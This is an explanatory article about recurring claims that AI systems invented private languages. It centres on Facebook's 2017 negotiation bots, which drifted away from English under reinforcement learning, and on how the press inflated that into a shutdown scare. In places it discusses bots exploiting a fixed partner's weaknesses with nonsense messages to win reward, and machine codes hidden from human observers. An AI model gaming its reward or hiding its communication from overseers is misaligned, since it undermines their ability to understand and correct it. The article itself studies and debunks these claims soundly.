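# Claims that AI systems invented their own language: what happened and how it was reported

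## What people have meant by an AI's "own language"

Several times since 2016, news reports have claimed that an artificial intelligence (AI) system made up a "language" of its own. Each claim started from a real piece of work, which the people behind it had described in public, but the thing that got the name "language" was different each time. The main episodes are these:

- November 2016: Google researchers built one translation system for many languages and found that it could translate between some pairs for which its training data held no paired examples. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, saw hints in it of an interlingua, a representation of meaning that is the same whichever human language the sentence came from.
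- June 2017: At Facebook's AI laboratory, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. In some training runs the bots' messages stopped being normal English.
- June 2022: Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, reported that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced pictures of birds in response to a nonsense phrase.
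- February 2025: Two engineers at a London hackathon, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, built Gibberlink, a demonstration in which two voice agents begin a hotel booking in English and then switch to machine-readable sound. The date comes from the speaker page that the conference organiser AI Engineer keeps for Starkov.

### Networks, tokens and two ways of training

All of these systems are neural networks or run on one. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have trillions of them, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the subject for mathematicians. Numbers go in, a series of layers combines and transforms them, and other numbers come out. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output does better on some measure. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, so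 its behaviour can surprise the people who built it.

Text has to become numbers before a network can process it. A program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's system usually used 32,000 word pieces, shared by all its languages. In the Facebook experiment, all tokens that occurred fewer than 20 times in the data became a single "unknown" token. The bots could repeat and rearrange the tokens on their list, but they could not create new ones. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text. It writes by choosing a token from its predictions, adding it to the text and predicting again.

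The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called an internal representation. The Facebook model used 256 numbers for each token of dialogue, and the lists that the researchers studied in the Google system had 1,024. A person cannot read the meaning of a list directly, but researchers can measure the distance between two lists, and inputs that the network handles in similar ways tend to have lists that are close together.

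Supervised learning trains a model to reproduce examples. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 bargaining dialogues between people and trained their model to predict what those people had written. The error on each token (the "loss") is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token the person wrote. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. A model can lower the total only by predicting human wording better, so supervised learning makes its text more like human writing.

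In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores instead of examples to copy. Training makes the actions that led to a high score more likely. In the bargaining task, a bot's score was the value of the items it ended up with, at most 10 points, or zero if the two sides recorded different deals. Grammar did not affect the score, so a garbled message that won the hats earned as much as a well-formed sentence that won them. Unless the researchers added something to keep the text in English, it could drift away from English.

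### Four things with one name

Text that drifts in this way looks more like talk than the other cases do. Lewis and colleagues found that when both bots kept learning at once, their messages moved away from human language, a change researchers call language drift. The messages still consist of English tokens, and the bots do exchange them, so it is at least reasonable to ask whether the odd wording carried information from one bot to the other.

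The Google claim was about the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside a network. Johnson and colleagues found that in several of their models, sentences with the same meaning had similar representations, whatever human language they were in. In other models, this grouping by meaning was less clean. One part of the network computes these lists and another part uses them, which could loosely be described as sending and receiving. But every neural network passes numbers from layer to layer, so by that standard every network has a "language", and the Google result would not be news.

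When a person typed "Apoploe vesrreaitais" into DALL-E 2, the program tended to return pictures of birds, though nobody had adopted the phrase as a name for them. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a written prompt into numbers, may by chance give the nonsense phrase numbers close to those for "bird".

Gibberlink used a sound format that people had written. According to *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum that reprints Starkov's answers to common questions, the agents had instructions to switch to this format if the other side was also an AI agent and agreed to the change. The sound came from ggwave, an existing software library that sends data as audio, and Starkov pointed out that dial-up modems had used similar methods since the 1980s. Even so, ElevenLabs, whose voice software the agents ran on, calls the project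 "AI's secret language" on its showcase page, *Gibberlink*.

A code is any convention, however limited, by which a sender's signals carry information to a receiver. A protocol is a code that people designed and wrote down for machines to use, such as the one ggwave uses. A language is much more than either, because it is a general system of words and grammar that a community uses to say new things. An internal representation is a stage in one network's processing of its input, so it is none of these.

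### Does the word fit?

One could object that this definition of a language is too strict, because people use the word far more loosely every day. The linguist Mark Liberman of the University of Pennsylvania addressed this point in June 2017, when the journalist Adrienne LaFrance asked him whether the Facebook bots' output counted as language. Her article, which quotes him, is still available as a Nextgov reprint, *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). Liberman published his full answers on the blog Language Log in *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), which takes its title from a line in the bots' transcript.

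He began by conceding that linguists do not get to decide how everyone else uses the word "language". Linguists count sign languages as human languages, along with vernaculars that some people look down on as bad versions of an elite standard. Most would exclude "body language", though they still use the phrase. Python and JavaScript are clearly not languages in the sense that English and Japanese are, but everyone still calls them "computer languages".

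Liberman split the question in two. He first asked whether it is reasonable to call whatever the bots had developed a "language", and answered "Apparently so", since people already speak of the ones and zeros of "machine language", which programs usually generate to control hardware with no person involved. He then asked whether the bots' system is like a new kind of human language, such as a future version of English. He answered "Probably not", but added that there was too little information to tell.

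The "apparently so" is a very small concession. If the ones and zeros that drive a processor count as a language, then so does a modem's whistle, and "AI invents its own language" is true but almost trivial. The claim would be remarkable only in the sense that Liberman doubted.

Liberman gave two grounds for his doubt. The first was that the bots' system existed only as text, whereas human languages are fundamentally spoken or gestured. By itself this proves little. Pleyer, Perlman and colleagues, in *Beyond Hockett's 'Design Features of Language'*, stress that language can take different physical forms, and a 2025 press release about the team's work from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *65-year-old framework challenged by modern research*, adds the example of Protactile, which DeafBlind signers use through touch. If a system existed only in writing but let its users say anything,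 it would be peculiar, yet it would be hard to deny that it was a language. Liberman's second ground is stronger. It was unclear to him that the training had produced the structure of words, phrases and sentences that human languages have.

The linguist Charles Hockett drew up the best-known checklist of language features in 1960, with 13 "design features" that were supposed, taken together, to set human language apart. Two that matter here are productivity, the ability to make an unlimited number of new sentences, and displacement, the ability to talk about things that are not here and now. Pleyer and colleagues argue that the list is too static, and that many of its features develop through use, as people interact and pass a system on to new learners. According to the press release, productivity and displacement also appear to some extent in animal communication. A system can therefore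 have a feature in part, so it is often better to ask several narrower questions than to ask whether the system is a language.

### From one knock to a language

A small game illustrates the narrower questions. Ana can see a playing card, and Ben, who is behind a wall, has to work out what it is. They agree that one knock means yes and silence means no. Ben asks, "Is it red?" Ana knocks, and Ben learns that the card is red. This code works, but the knock means "yes, it is red" only because Ben asked the question in English, which supplies nearly all of the meaning.

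Now Ana and Ben have no English to rely on. Ana has a pack of 25 picture cards, showing five animals in five activities each. She and Ben could agree on a separate signal for every card, from one knock to 25, which would take 25 rules. Or they could use two groups of knocks separated by a pause, one for the animal and one for the activity. Ten rules then cover the whole pack, and Ana can report a sleeping horse even if that card has never come up before. This code builds messages from parts, but it is still far from a language. Ana cannot say that a card is missing or that the horse was awake yesterday, and she cannot ask Ben anything. If someone adds a sixth animal, she and Ben cannot use knocks to agree on a signal for it, whereas English speakers can introduce a new word by explaining it in English.

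The same game gives the questions to put to each of the four episodes.

1. Is there a sender and a receiver? Ana and Ben qualify; a single network working through a sentence does not, except in the stretched sense above. Where two parties both send and receive, they also need to use the signals alike. If one knock means yes from Ana and no from Ben, they have two codes between them. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of research on codes that artificial agents learn, makes the same point: agents that give words different meanings when sending and when receiving have separate codes and no common language.

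2. Does the signal carry information that the receiver uses? Suppose Ana knocks faithfully at every red card while Ben is wearing headphones. Anyone who watched only Ana would record a perfect code. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found artificial agents in this position: their messages gave information about their own next move and had no effect on the other player. They therefore separate "positive signaling", where a message depends statistically on what the sender observes or does, from "positive listening", where the receiver would have behaved differently had the message been blank. The way to check for listening is to change the message and see whether the behaviour changes. A printed transcript, however strange or orderly it looks, is not enough.

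3. Was the convention learned or programmed? If Ana and Ben write out their table and load it into two machines, the machines run a protocol. If the machines start with random knocks and training keeps whatever wins points, the code is learned. Some systems mix the two. In Gibberlink a language model judged whether the moment to switch had come, but people had written both the conditions for switching and the code that followed.

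4. Can new messages be composed from parts? The test is a message that nobody has sent before. Ana's 25 separate signals fail it and her two groups of knocks pass. Daras and Dimakis tried something similar when they joined their phrase for birds to another for bugs. Some of the resulting images showed birds eating bugs and others did not, and the word that joined the two phrases was the English "eating".

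5. Can people decode it? A neighbour who hears Ben's questions would work out the one-knock code within minutes. The 25-signal table would take longer, and he would need to see the cards. That a listener understands nothing at first hearing is weak evidence of anything, since the same is true of Morse code for most people.

6. Was anything concealed? People easily confuse this with the question about decoding. Encryption conceals: as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it, it puts information into a form that only authorised parties with the right key can read. For a code to be secret in that sense, something in its design or its training has to keep an outsider from the content. Gibberlink's beeps mean nothing to a person who overhears them, but the project's code is open source, and anyone can play a recording of the call to a public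 web page and read the messages.

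## The training experiment: how Facebook's negotiation bots drifted from English

The Facebook experiment is the only one of the four episodes in which two systems exchanged messages while training changed both of them, so it is the case in which machines are most likely to have developed a code of their own. But Lewis and colleagues wanted bots that could bargain with people in English. They describe what happened when both bots kept learning in only one sentence, to explain a choice they made about the training.

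### The game

Two players must divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls that both can see. Each has a private list of point values, which makes the whole pool worth 10 points to that player. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the two can never both score 10. They chat until one marks that they have a deal, and then each separately records who gets what. If the records differ, neither scores. After ten turns a player may also walk away, which leaves both with zero.

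Lewis and colleagues print one game in which a trained bot and a person had to divide one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to the bot, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The book was worth 3 points to the person, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The bot opened by offering the balls in return for the hat and the book. The person refused and proposed to take the book and leave everything else, which would have given the bot 4 points and the person 3. The bot replied "Ok" and then restated its first demand. The person asked whether all the balls were included, and accepted. The bot scored 10 and the person 6, both more than they would have scored under the person's proposal.

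That misplaced "Ok" was a common fault. The bots often began a message by agreeing, then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this happened because, in human dialogues, messages that begin with "I agree" tend to come at the end, and the partner rarely haggles after them. A bot can learn to associate the words with that outcome without using them as people do. These were the bots that stayed close to English, so odd usage did not begin with the famous transcript.

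Lewis and colleagues collected the human dialogues through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid workers 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. The 5,808 dialogues covered 2,236 combinations of items and values, and the researchers set aside 252 of these combinations for testing. Dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. About 80% ended in a deal, and the average score was 6.0.

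### From imitation to points

Lewis and colleagues turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. An example starts with six numbers, the count and value of each type of item. The messages follow, each marked to show which player wrote it, and the example ends with the division the players recorded. The bot is a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary of the text with every token and uses it to predict the next one. A separate part of the network processes the finished dialogue and selects the division to record. The bot uses the same weights to read its partner's messages and to write its own, so training that changes how it writes can also change how it reads.

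Supervised learning on these examples produced a bot that wrote fluent English but bargained badly. *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides for a talk about the work, illustrates the problem with a player who says "I'll take everything" and a bot that answers "Sounds good to me!" The bot had learned what people tend to write, and people often agree. When it practiced negotiating with other bots, 76% of its messages were copied exactly from the training data.

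Reinforcement learning was supposed to make it a better negotiator. The bot held practice talks with another bot, and after each one training gave every token that the learning bot had written a credit *R*:

*R* = γ^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − μ)

Here *r* is the bot's score in that dialogue and μ is the running average of its scores. *T* is the length of the dialogue and *t* is the token's position, so *T* − *t* is the number of steps from the token to the end. The discount factor γ (gamma) was 0.95, so tokens near the end got more credit.

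Suppose the bot scores 10, as in the deal over the book and the hat, and its average so far is 6. The last token of the dialogue gets a credit of 10 − 6, or 4. The credit is multiplied by 0.95 for each step back from the end, so a token ten steps back gets 0.95¹⁰ × 4, or about 2.4. A token fifty steps back, roughly where a human dialogue of average length would begin, gets about 0.3. If the talk had ended without a deal, the score would have been 0, and the token ten steps back would have got about −3.6.

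Training then makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely. For each token, the network's weights change by *R* × ∇log *p*, where *R* is the token's credit, *p* is the probability the bot gave the token, and ∇log *p* is the direction in which the weights must move to raise *p*.

The calculation uses only the bot's points, its earlier points, a position, a length and the bot's own probabilities. It includes no human sentences or grammar rules, so a garbled message could earn as much as a well-formed one. Dhruv Batra, a co-author and then a visiting researcher from Georgia Tech, told Fast Company, "There was no reward to sticking to English language." Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* repeated the remark.

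Training also makes every token the bot wrote in a successful negotiation more likely, including those that did nothing to bring about the deal, and it does not penalize long messages. This is relevant to the transcript, which is full of repetition.

### How the wording can slip, and what held it in place

Each bot picks its tokens partly at random, so it sometimes makes mistakes. If Bob writes "i i can have the hats" and the negotiation ends well for him, training gives positive credit to every token he wrote, including the extra "i", and he becomes slightly more likely to write it again. If Alice is also learning, she then sees the doubled word more often, and training reinforces whichever of her replies to it lead to good deals for her. Over time, Alice may come to respond to the doubled word in a predictable way that helps Bob score points. Nothing in either bot's updates favours the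 normal wording.

Lewis and colleagues did not trace the drift step by step, so this is only a sketch of how it could happen, but it shows why it matters that both bots learn. Both start in English because they begin as copies of the supervised model. After that, whether a message is good depends on how the current partner responds to it, and the partner keeps changing. In this sketch, a habit can also spread before it means anything, just because it was present when a deal went well.

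As a precaution, the researchers let only one bot learn. Its partner was a supervised model with fixed weights, so it kept responding as a model of human talk, and the two could not adapt to each other's new habits. Facebook wrote in its blog post announcing the work that when both bots learned, the wording diverged "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating", a phrase that later caused a lot of trouble.

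The other precaution was to continue some supervised learning alongside the reinforcement learning. After every four reinforcement updates, the bot got one supervised update on 16 examples of human dialogue. This phase comprised 4,086 practice talks. If each led to one reinforcement update, the bot also went through about 1,000 supervised updates, using about 16,000 human examples in total. Each supervised update penalised the bot for giving low probability to what a person had written, whereas the reward formula did not compare the bot's language with English.

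A fixed partner alone would not have been enough to keep the learning bot's messages in English. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, a follow-up on the same game, point out that a learning bot can win points with "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" that the other model never met in its own training. A network returns some reply to any input, and if its reply to nonsense happens to be an acceptance, the learning bot is rewarded for sending the nonsense. The learning bot is then exploiting a weakness in a model that does not change, so the two bots need no shared convention, and the message may carry no information.

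Yarats and Lewis tried a more thorough remedy by separating what a bot proposes from how it words the proposal. Their network first picks one of 50 learned plans for the next message, and another part turns the plan into words. They then let reinforcement learning adjust only the choice of plan, so the part that produces the words stayed as it was after training on human dialogues. When they let it adjust the whole network instead, the bot could reach high scores only with poor language. When it adjusted only the choice of plan, the bot reached higher scores than before and its language stayed close to human usage. People who talked with this bot rated its language 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, while people rated each other's language 3.85.

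On this task at least, a bot could bargain much better without changing its English, so good scores did not require the drifted wording, even if it offered some advantage. This result also bears on the popular explanation that the bots drifted because English was too clumsy for machines and they found something more efficient.

### How well the English-speaking bots bargained

Lewis and colleagues used perplexity to measure how far their trained bot had moved from human wording. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 means that predicting a person's next word is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among five equally likely words. On the test dialogues, the supervised bot had a perplexity of 5.47 and the bot with added reinforcement learning had 5.86. The typical probability the model gave to the word a person had used therefore fell from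 about 18% to about 17%.

That is a small shift, and Lewis and colleagues note that it may partly reflect different decisions about what to propose rather than worse English, since a bot that bargains harder will be worse at predicting people who give in easily. More importantly, the 5.86 is for a bot that had a fixed partner and regular supervised updates. The paper gives no perplexity for the bots that drifted together.

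The researchers tested four versions of the bot, two of which used a form of planning called "rollouts". Before sending a message, a bot using rollouts drafts ten candidates, simulates five possible continuations of the negotiation for each, and sends the candidate with the best average result. The table lists the bot's score first and its partner's second, and counts a negotiation without a deal as zero.

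| Version of the bot | Score against the supervised bot | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning was a clear success against the supervised bot but much less so against people. Lewis and colleagues write that their bots with reinforcement learning outperformed supervised ones in negotiations with humans. This is true of the margin, since the bot trailed its human partners by 0.7 points instead of 1.1, but its own average fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because more people walked away. The version with both techniques beat its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, but it closed a deal in only 57.2% of its talks.

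The bots had learned to keep repeating their demands, which works on a model that tends to agree but annoys people. In one exchange from Lewis's slides, the person asks "Are you reading what I am saying ?" and the bot repeats that it will take the balls and hat, as it does again later. Yarats and Lewis later found that the bot repeated a message in 12% of its dialogues when reinforcement learning could adjust the whole network, with supervised updates mixed in, and in 1% when reinforcement learning could adjust only the plans.

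None of this is evidence about an invented code. The researchers told the people in their tests that their partner was another person, and few seemed to realise otherwise. That would hardly have been possible if the bots had written messages like Alice's.

### What Bob and Alice wrote

The only well-known sample of the drifted text is a twelve-message exchange between bots labelled Bob and Alice, which LaFrance published in June 2017 and Nextgov reprinted in full. Bob opens with "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice answers "balls have zero to me", repeating "to me" until it has appeared eight times. Bob writes "you i everything else", and Alice replies "balls have a ball to me", again repeating the ending. Bob's next message is "i i can i i i everything else", followed later by a single "i" and more full stops. Alice returns to "balls have zero", written in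 one message as "balls have 0".

Lewis showed most of the same exchange, with tiny differences, in his talk. He showed it just before a slide listing the fixed partner and the supervised updates as ways to keep the language human-like, so it presumably comes from training without those precautions.

Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* quotes Batra telling Fast Company that agents drift away from understandable language and invent codewords. If one agent says "the" five times, he explained, the other might take it to mean that the first wants five copies of an item. He compared this to the shorthand that human communities create.

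Batra's example is a sensible explanation of how a code could work, but it has problems as a reading of this transcript. Batra was illustrating what repetition could mean, not decoding a particular message, and the word "the" does not appear in the transcript. Alice's eight "to me"s cannot be a count of items either, because a pool never held more than seven. The messages are also not much of a shorthand, since they are about 20 tokens long, counting full stops, while the messages people wrote in the training data averaged 7.6 words.

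In a Fortune article, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, Kahn (2026) translates Bob's message "i i can i i i everything else" as the bot's way of claiming three items and leaving the rest to its partner. To get this, one has to count the three "i"s after "can", ignore the two before it, and supply the partner, because the message does not contain the word "you". Other messages from Bob do contain "you", and the translation does not explain the word's role in them.

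Under the same counting rule, Bob spends the rest of the exchange asking for two items, then one, then three, then one with nothing about the remainder, then five, then three again. That is a strange but possible way to haggle. The translation cannot be checked because the published exchange does not include the items in the pool, their value to each bot or the division that the bots recorded at the end. If Bob did end up with three items, the translation would gain a little support. Without that information, a reader can attach almost any meaning to the repeated words.

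Alice's half can also be read much more plainly, without codewords. "Balls have zero to me" looks like a damaged version of "the balls have zero value to me", which would be useful to say in this game, but "balls have a ball to me" fits this reading less well.

A better argument that the bots were conveying information comes from a spokesperson for the Facebook laboratory, who told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still led to successful negotiations. One book, one hat and three balls can be divided between two bots in 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 ways, so bots choosing at random would record matching divisions about 6% of the time. If the drifted bots did much better than that, they were coordinating somehow.

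But the bots could have coordinated without using the messages. Suppose training had led Bob always to record the books and hats as his, and Alice always to record the balls as hers. Every game would end in a deal, whatever they wrote. The full set of items is worth 10 points to each player, so if both players' values come from the same random process, this split would earn them an average of 10 points between them. That is close to the 10.9 that the supervised bots averaged together when bargaining in fluent English. "Sometimes" is therefore very weak evidence. One would need to know how often the drifted bots made deals, and how often they still did when someone blanked out the messages.

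On Language Log, Liberman called the transcript "strikingly reminiscent" of what Google Translate returned for certain kinds of nonsense input. He had written several posts about this that spring, including one titled "The sphere of the sphere is the sphere of the sphere". Google Translate had no negotiating partner, so the repetition in its output cannot have been a message to one.

A network that writes one token at a time can get stuck like this. Once it has produced "to me to me", another "to me" becomes likely, and each repetition adds to the effect. In the Facebook experiment, Lewis and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which would have made this worse. This setting in effect squares every probability and then rescales them all to add up to 1. If a network gives another "to me" a probability of 0.8 and stopping a probability of 0.2, the setting raises the 0.8 to 0.94. The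 chance of eight repetitions in a row rises from about 17% to about 62%. Reinforcement learning can then entrench the repetition, because it credits every token in a negotiation that ended well, including each repeated "to me".

These readings are partly compatible. Alice's repeated ending could be a loop even if Bob learned something from her choice between "zero" and "a ball", and the number of Bob's "i"s could have mattered even if his full stops did not. But the loop explanation has the advantage of accounting for the text's most striking feature using only what researchers already knew about such networks. The quantity reading also requires that the partner responded to the number of repetitions, which nobody has shown.

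There is even less reason to think the bots were hiding anything. Their scores depended on the deal, and they received no reward for concealing anything from human observers. Batra told Kahn in 2026 that people "want to read in meaning" and see intention in things with reasonable mechanistic explanations.

### The missing measurement

Anyone with access to the drifted bots could have tested fairly easily whether the repetition stood for quantities. They could have run a few thousand games and checked whether the number of "i"s in Bob's messages rose and fell with the number of items he valued or received. This would have shown whether the messages carried that information. To find out whether Alice used it, they could have stopped a game halfway, changed "i i i" to "i", and let her continue. If the edited negotiations led to the same deals as the originals, the repetition was padding.

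No published result of this kind seems to exist. Lewis and colleagues do not report one, and their released code does not produce one by default. In the sample log that accompanies Facebook AI Research's *end-to-end-negotiator*, the summary statistics include the length of the talks, the share that ended in agreement, the points on each side and the number of unique messages. But the log does record the pool, both sets of values and both final divisions for every game, information that the famous transcript lacks. Yarats and Lewis measured perplexity, scores and human ratings, which show how far a bot has moved from English but not what its new wording does.

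Later researchers have trained other models on the same game with both sides learning. Their experiments can show whether joint training has to end in gibberish, but not what Bob's "i i i" did, because the researchers did not rebuild the 2017 bots.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, play 500 games against each other. They trained the model on the dialogues with above-average scores and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. As in 2017, selection was based on points, and the model on both sides changed in each round. Yet people could bargain better with the trained model than with the original. In the original version of the game, the share of talks with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%, and the model's average score against them rose from 0.8 to 4.9. The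 dialogues became shorter and the vocabulary tended to shrink, but the text still worked as English. The starting point may explain part of the difference, since GPT-3.5 had learned from vastly more text than the 5,808 dialogues used in 2017. The method was also gentler, because the model learned by imitating whole dialogues that it had produced while it was still fluent.

*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original set-up. It trained two separate language models from the Qwen-3.5 family at the same time, each for its own points. Unlike the 2017 formula, its training objective subtracts a penalty (a KL penalty) that grows as a model's token probabilities move away from those of its starting version. Like the 2017 formula, the penalty does not specify English, but it keeps the wording near human usage because the starting version had learned from human text.

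The better of their two larger bots then reached a deal in 98.4% of games with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another company's model that had taken no part in the bot's training. A bot that relied on a private code should do badly with a model that doesn't share it, so this result is indirect evidence about what the bot's messages meant, and it is better evidence than any from 2017.

The comparison also shows that a bot trained with a fixed partner can do poorly with others. One of the smaller bots of Wang and colleagues, trained against a partner that never changed, made a deal with that partner in 86.5% of games but with a copy of itself in only 17.9%. Facebook's bot showed a smaller gap in 2017, closing 89.9% of its talks with the supervised bot and 67.3% of those with people. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* describes the same trade-off, in which a learning Alice becomes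 aggressive when Bob is fixed. It proposes updating Bob as well, using newly annotated data for the unfamiliar moves that come up during training.

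## The press record: how the Facebook story changed between June and August 2017

Facebook announced the work in a blog post on 14 June 2017 and released the code at the same time. The post described the two measures that kept the bots close to English, a fixed partner and continued training on human dialogues. Reports that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm began about six weeks later, but the training runs they referred to had ended before the post appeared.

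### June: odd, but not alarming

In their research paper, Lewis and colleagues wrote that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language", but they gave no example. The company's blog twice described this divergence as a "language" of the bots' own, so the press did not invent that description.

Adrienne LaFrance noticed the line and built her first Atlantic article on the subject, published on 16 June, around that one sentence about training. A blog post from the same day reproduces part of the article under its title, *An Artificial Intelligence Developed Its Own Non-Human Language* (2017). LaFrance told readers who felt no wonder at the news to go and watch *Blade Runner*, but she also reported that the researchers had responded to the problem by using a fixed supervised model. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) shared the article that day as promising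 news for poets.

The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) followed on 19 June. It immediately qualified the claim with "well, kinda" and called the result "mostly gibberish". It also wrongly reported that the bots had begun to deviate from "scripted norms", although they had no script. Other outlets repeated the error about the script but left out the description of the result as gibberish.

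LaFrance's second article, which Language Log dates to 20 June, contained the Bob and Alice transcript. In the Nextgov reprint, she says the researchers had to change the training "to actually follow what the bots were saying", and adds in brackets that Facebook wanted bots that could eventually talk with its users. Only the second reason matches what the researchers said. The first suggests that they could no longer understand their bots, and later reports built on that suggestion.

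She also reported, citing Facebook's spokesperson, that in other runs the researchers adjusted the model and got readable conversations, but the bots bargained badly. Later coverage ignored this. Unreadable text was one of several problems in training, and the researchers treated it like the others.

The World Economic Forum's retelling, *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language*, still described the researchers as simply tweaking their model, and assured readers that the singularity was not imminent. It guessed that the new language was "probably the most baffling and thrilling development" for the researchers, but Lewis later told the fact-checking site Snopes that it was "not important or particularly surprising". The June coverage overstated how much the drift meant to the researchers, but it did not report that anyone had panicked or shut the system down.

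### Fast Company's version

On 14 July, Fast Company's design site, Co.Design, published an article by Mark Wilson headlined *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017). The line below the headline ends "Then they stopped it." A thread from the next morning on the community site MetaFilter preserves both, with the headline as the thread's title.

Wilson had interviewed Lewis and Batra, and he correctly reported that Facebook made the change because it was interested in bots that could talk to people. Snopes found almost no fear-mongering in his article. But the long passage Snopes quotes from it makes three claims that later articles copied, and the paper supports none of them.

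One mistaken claim is that the two bots formed a "generative adversarial network", in which one network (the generator) produces fakes, such as pictures, and another (the discriminator) is trained to distinguish them from real examples. Scientific American, in an article about Facebook's work on these networks, describes the generator as trying to fool the discriminator. Neither Bob nor Alice judged whether the other's messages were genuine, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. Lewis and colleagues write that negotiation has "adversarial elements", which may be where the confusion began. The label also makes the bots' drift from English harder to understand. A discriminator that compared their messages with human ones would have detected "to me to me to me" immediately, and training against it would have pushed the bots back towards English.

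Wilson also wrote that the researchers realised they had made "a mistake in programming", meaning that they had given the bots no reward for using English. Batra confirmed to him that there was no such reward. But the program did what the researchers had written it to do, and their remedy did not add the reward, so the published system lacks it too. The early set-up could be called a mistake in a looser sense, since the researchers wanted English and had not done enough to secure it, but much experimental work involves mistakes of that kind.

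The last of the three claims is that the bots had learned to get the best deal "with more speed and efficiency". No measurement supports this. The paper gives neither scores nor dialogue lengths for the bots that drifted together, and their published messages are longer than the human ones. Wilson also reported Batra's speculation about what machine codes could do in principle. According to The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can't Understand*, Batra said that a single special token could stand for a very complicated thought. That may be so, but there was no complicated thought to compress here, because these bots were dividing at most seven items of three kinds.

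In Slashdot's summary of the article, a researcher also worries that people cannot see how complex AIs think, and that conversations between AIs would make this worse. This concern, which mattered later, is reasonable for future systems, but neither the paper nor the blog gives it as a reason for changing the training.

Some readers were unimpressed from the start. Twenty-four minutes after the MetaFilter thread opened, a user called Pyry wrote that the text looked like output from a generator stuck in a loop, and that the researchers had probably stopped because the result was uninteresting, "not because they were afraid of creating skynet". Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Pyry had no inside knowledge and wrongly assumed that the model wrote letter by letter, but this mundane explanation was public two weeks before the headlines about Skynet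 appeared.

### From "stopped" to "shut down"

The day after Wilson's article appeared, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation. On 24 July the Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible", and on 25 July Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The dispute had nothing to do with the bots, but it made Facebook's six-week-old experiment topical.

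Retellings of Fast Company's article had meanwhile been making stronger claims. Wilson had written that drift into codewords had "been observed again, and again, and again", without saying by whom. Slashdot's summary of 16 July named Facebook as the observer, and its headline said that Facebook's AI "keeps inventing languages". Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* claimed that in every such case an AI had abandoned its training in English. Neither of the other two cases it described fits this claim. The bots in an OpenAI experiment had never been exposed to human language, and Google's translation system kept translating into ordinary languages.

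The same Digital Journal article is the earliest datable source for the shutdown. EE Journal (2017) carried its summary on 28 July, a day before the article that most accounts treat as the start of the scare. According to this summary, the researchers turned the system off because it "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017), a blog copy of the article, has a milder summary, in which they turned the system off when they realised that the AI was no longer using English. Digital Journal must have changed one summary into the other, but it is unclear which came first.

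The body of the article supports neither the headline nor the stronger summary. It never describes a shutdown. Near the end, the writer says there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether invented languages could let machines overrule their operators. This speculation about the future was reported as the researchers' motive for something they had done before June.

Digital Journal also compared Bob's "i i can i i i everything else" with the English phrase "I'll have three and you have everything else". One sentence earlier, it had explained the same message as Bob offering more items to Alice, which is the opposite move in a negotiation. The article did not address the contradiction.

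Other outlets worked from this version. PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* followed it closely and presented the new language's supposed efficiency as the bots' reason for inventing it. IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* credited Fast Company directly, but described the AI as "so good at its job that the plug was pulled".

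### Five publications between the researchers and the reader

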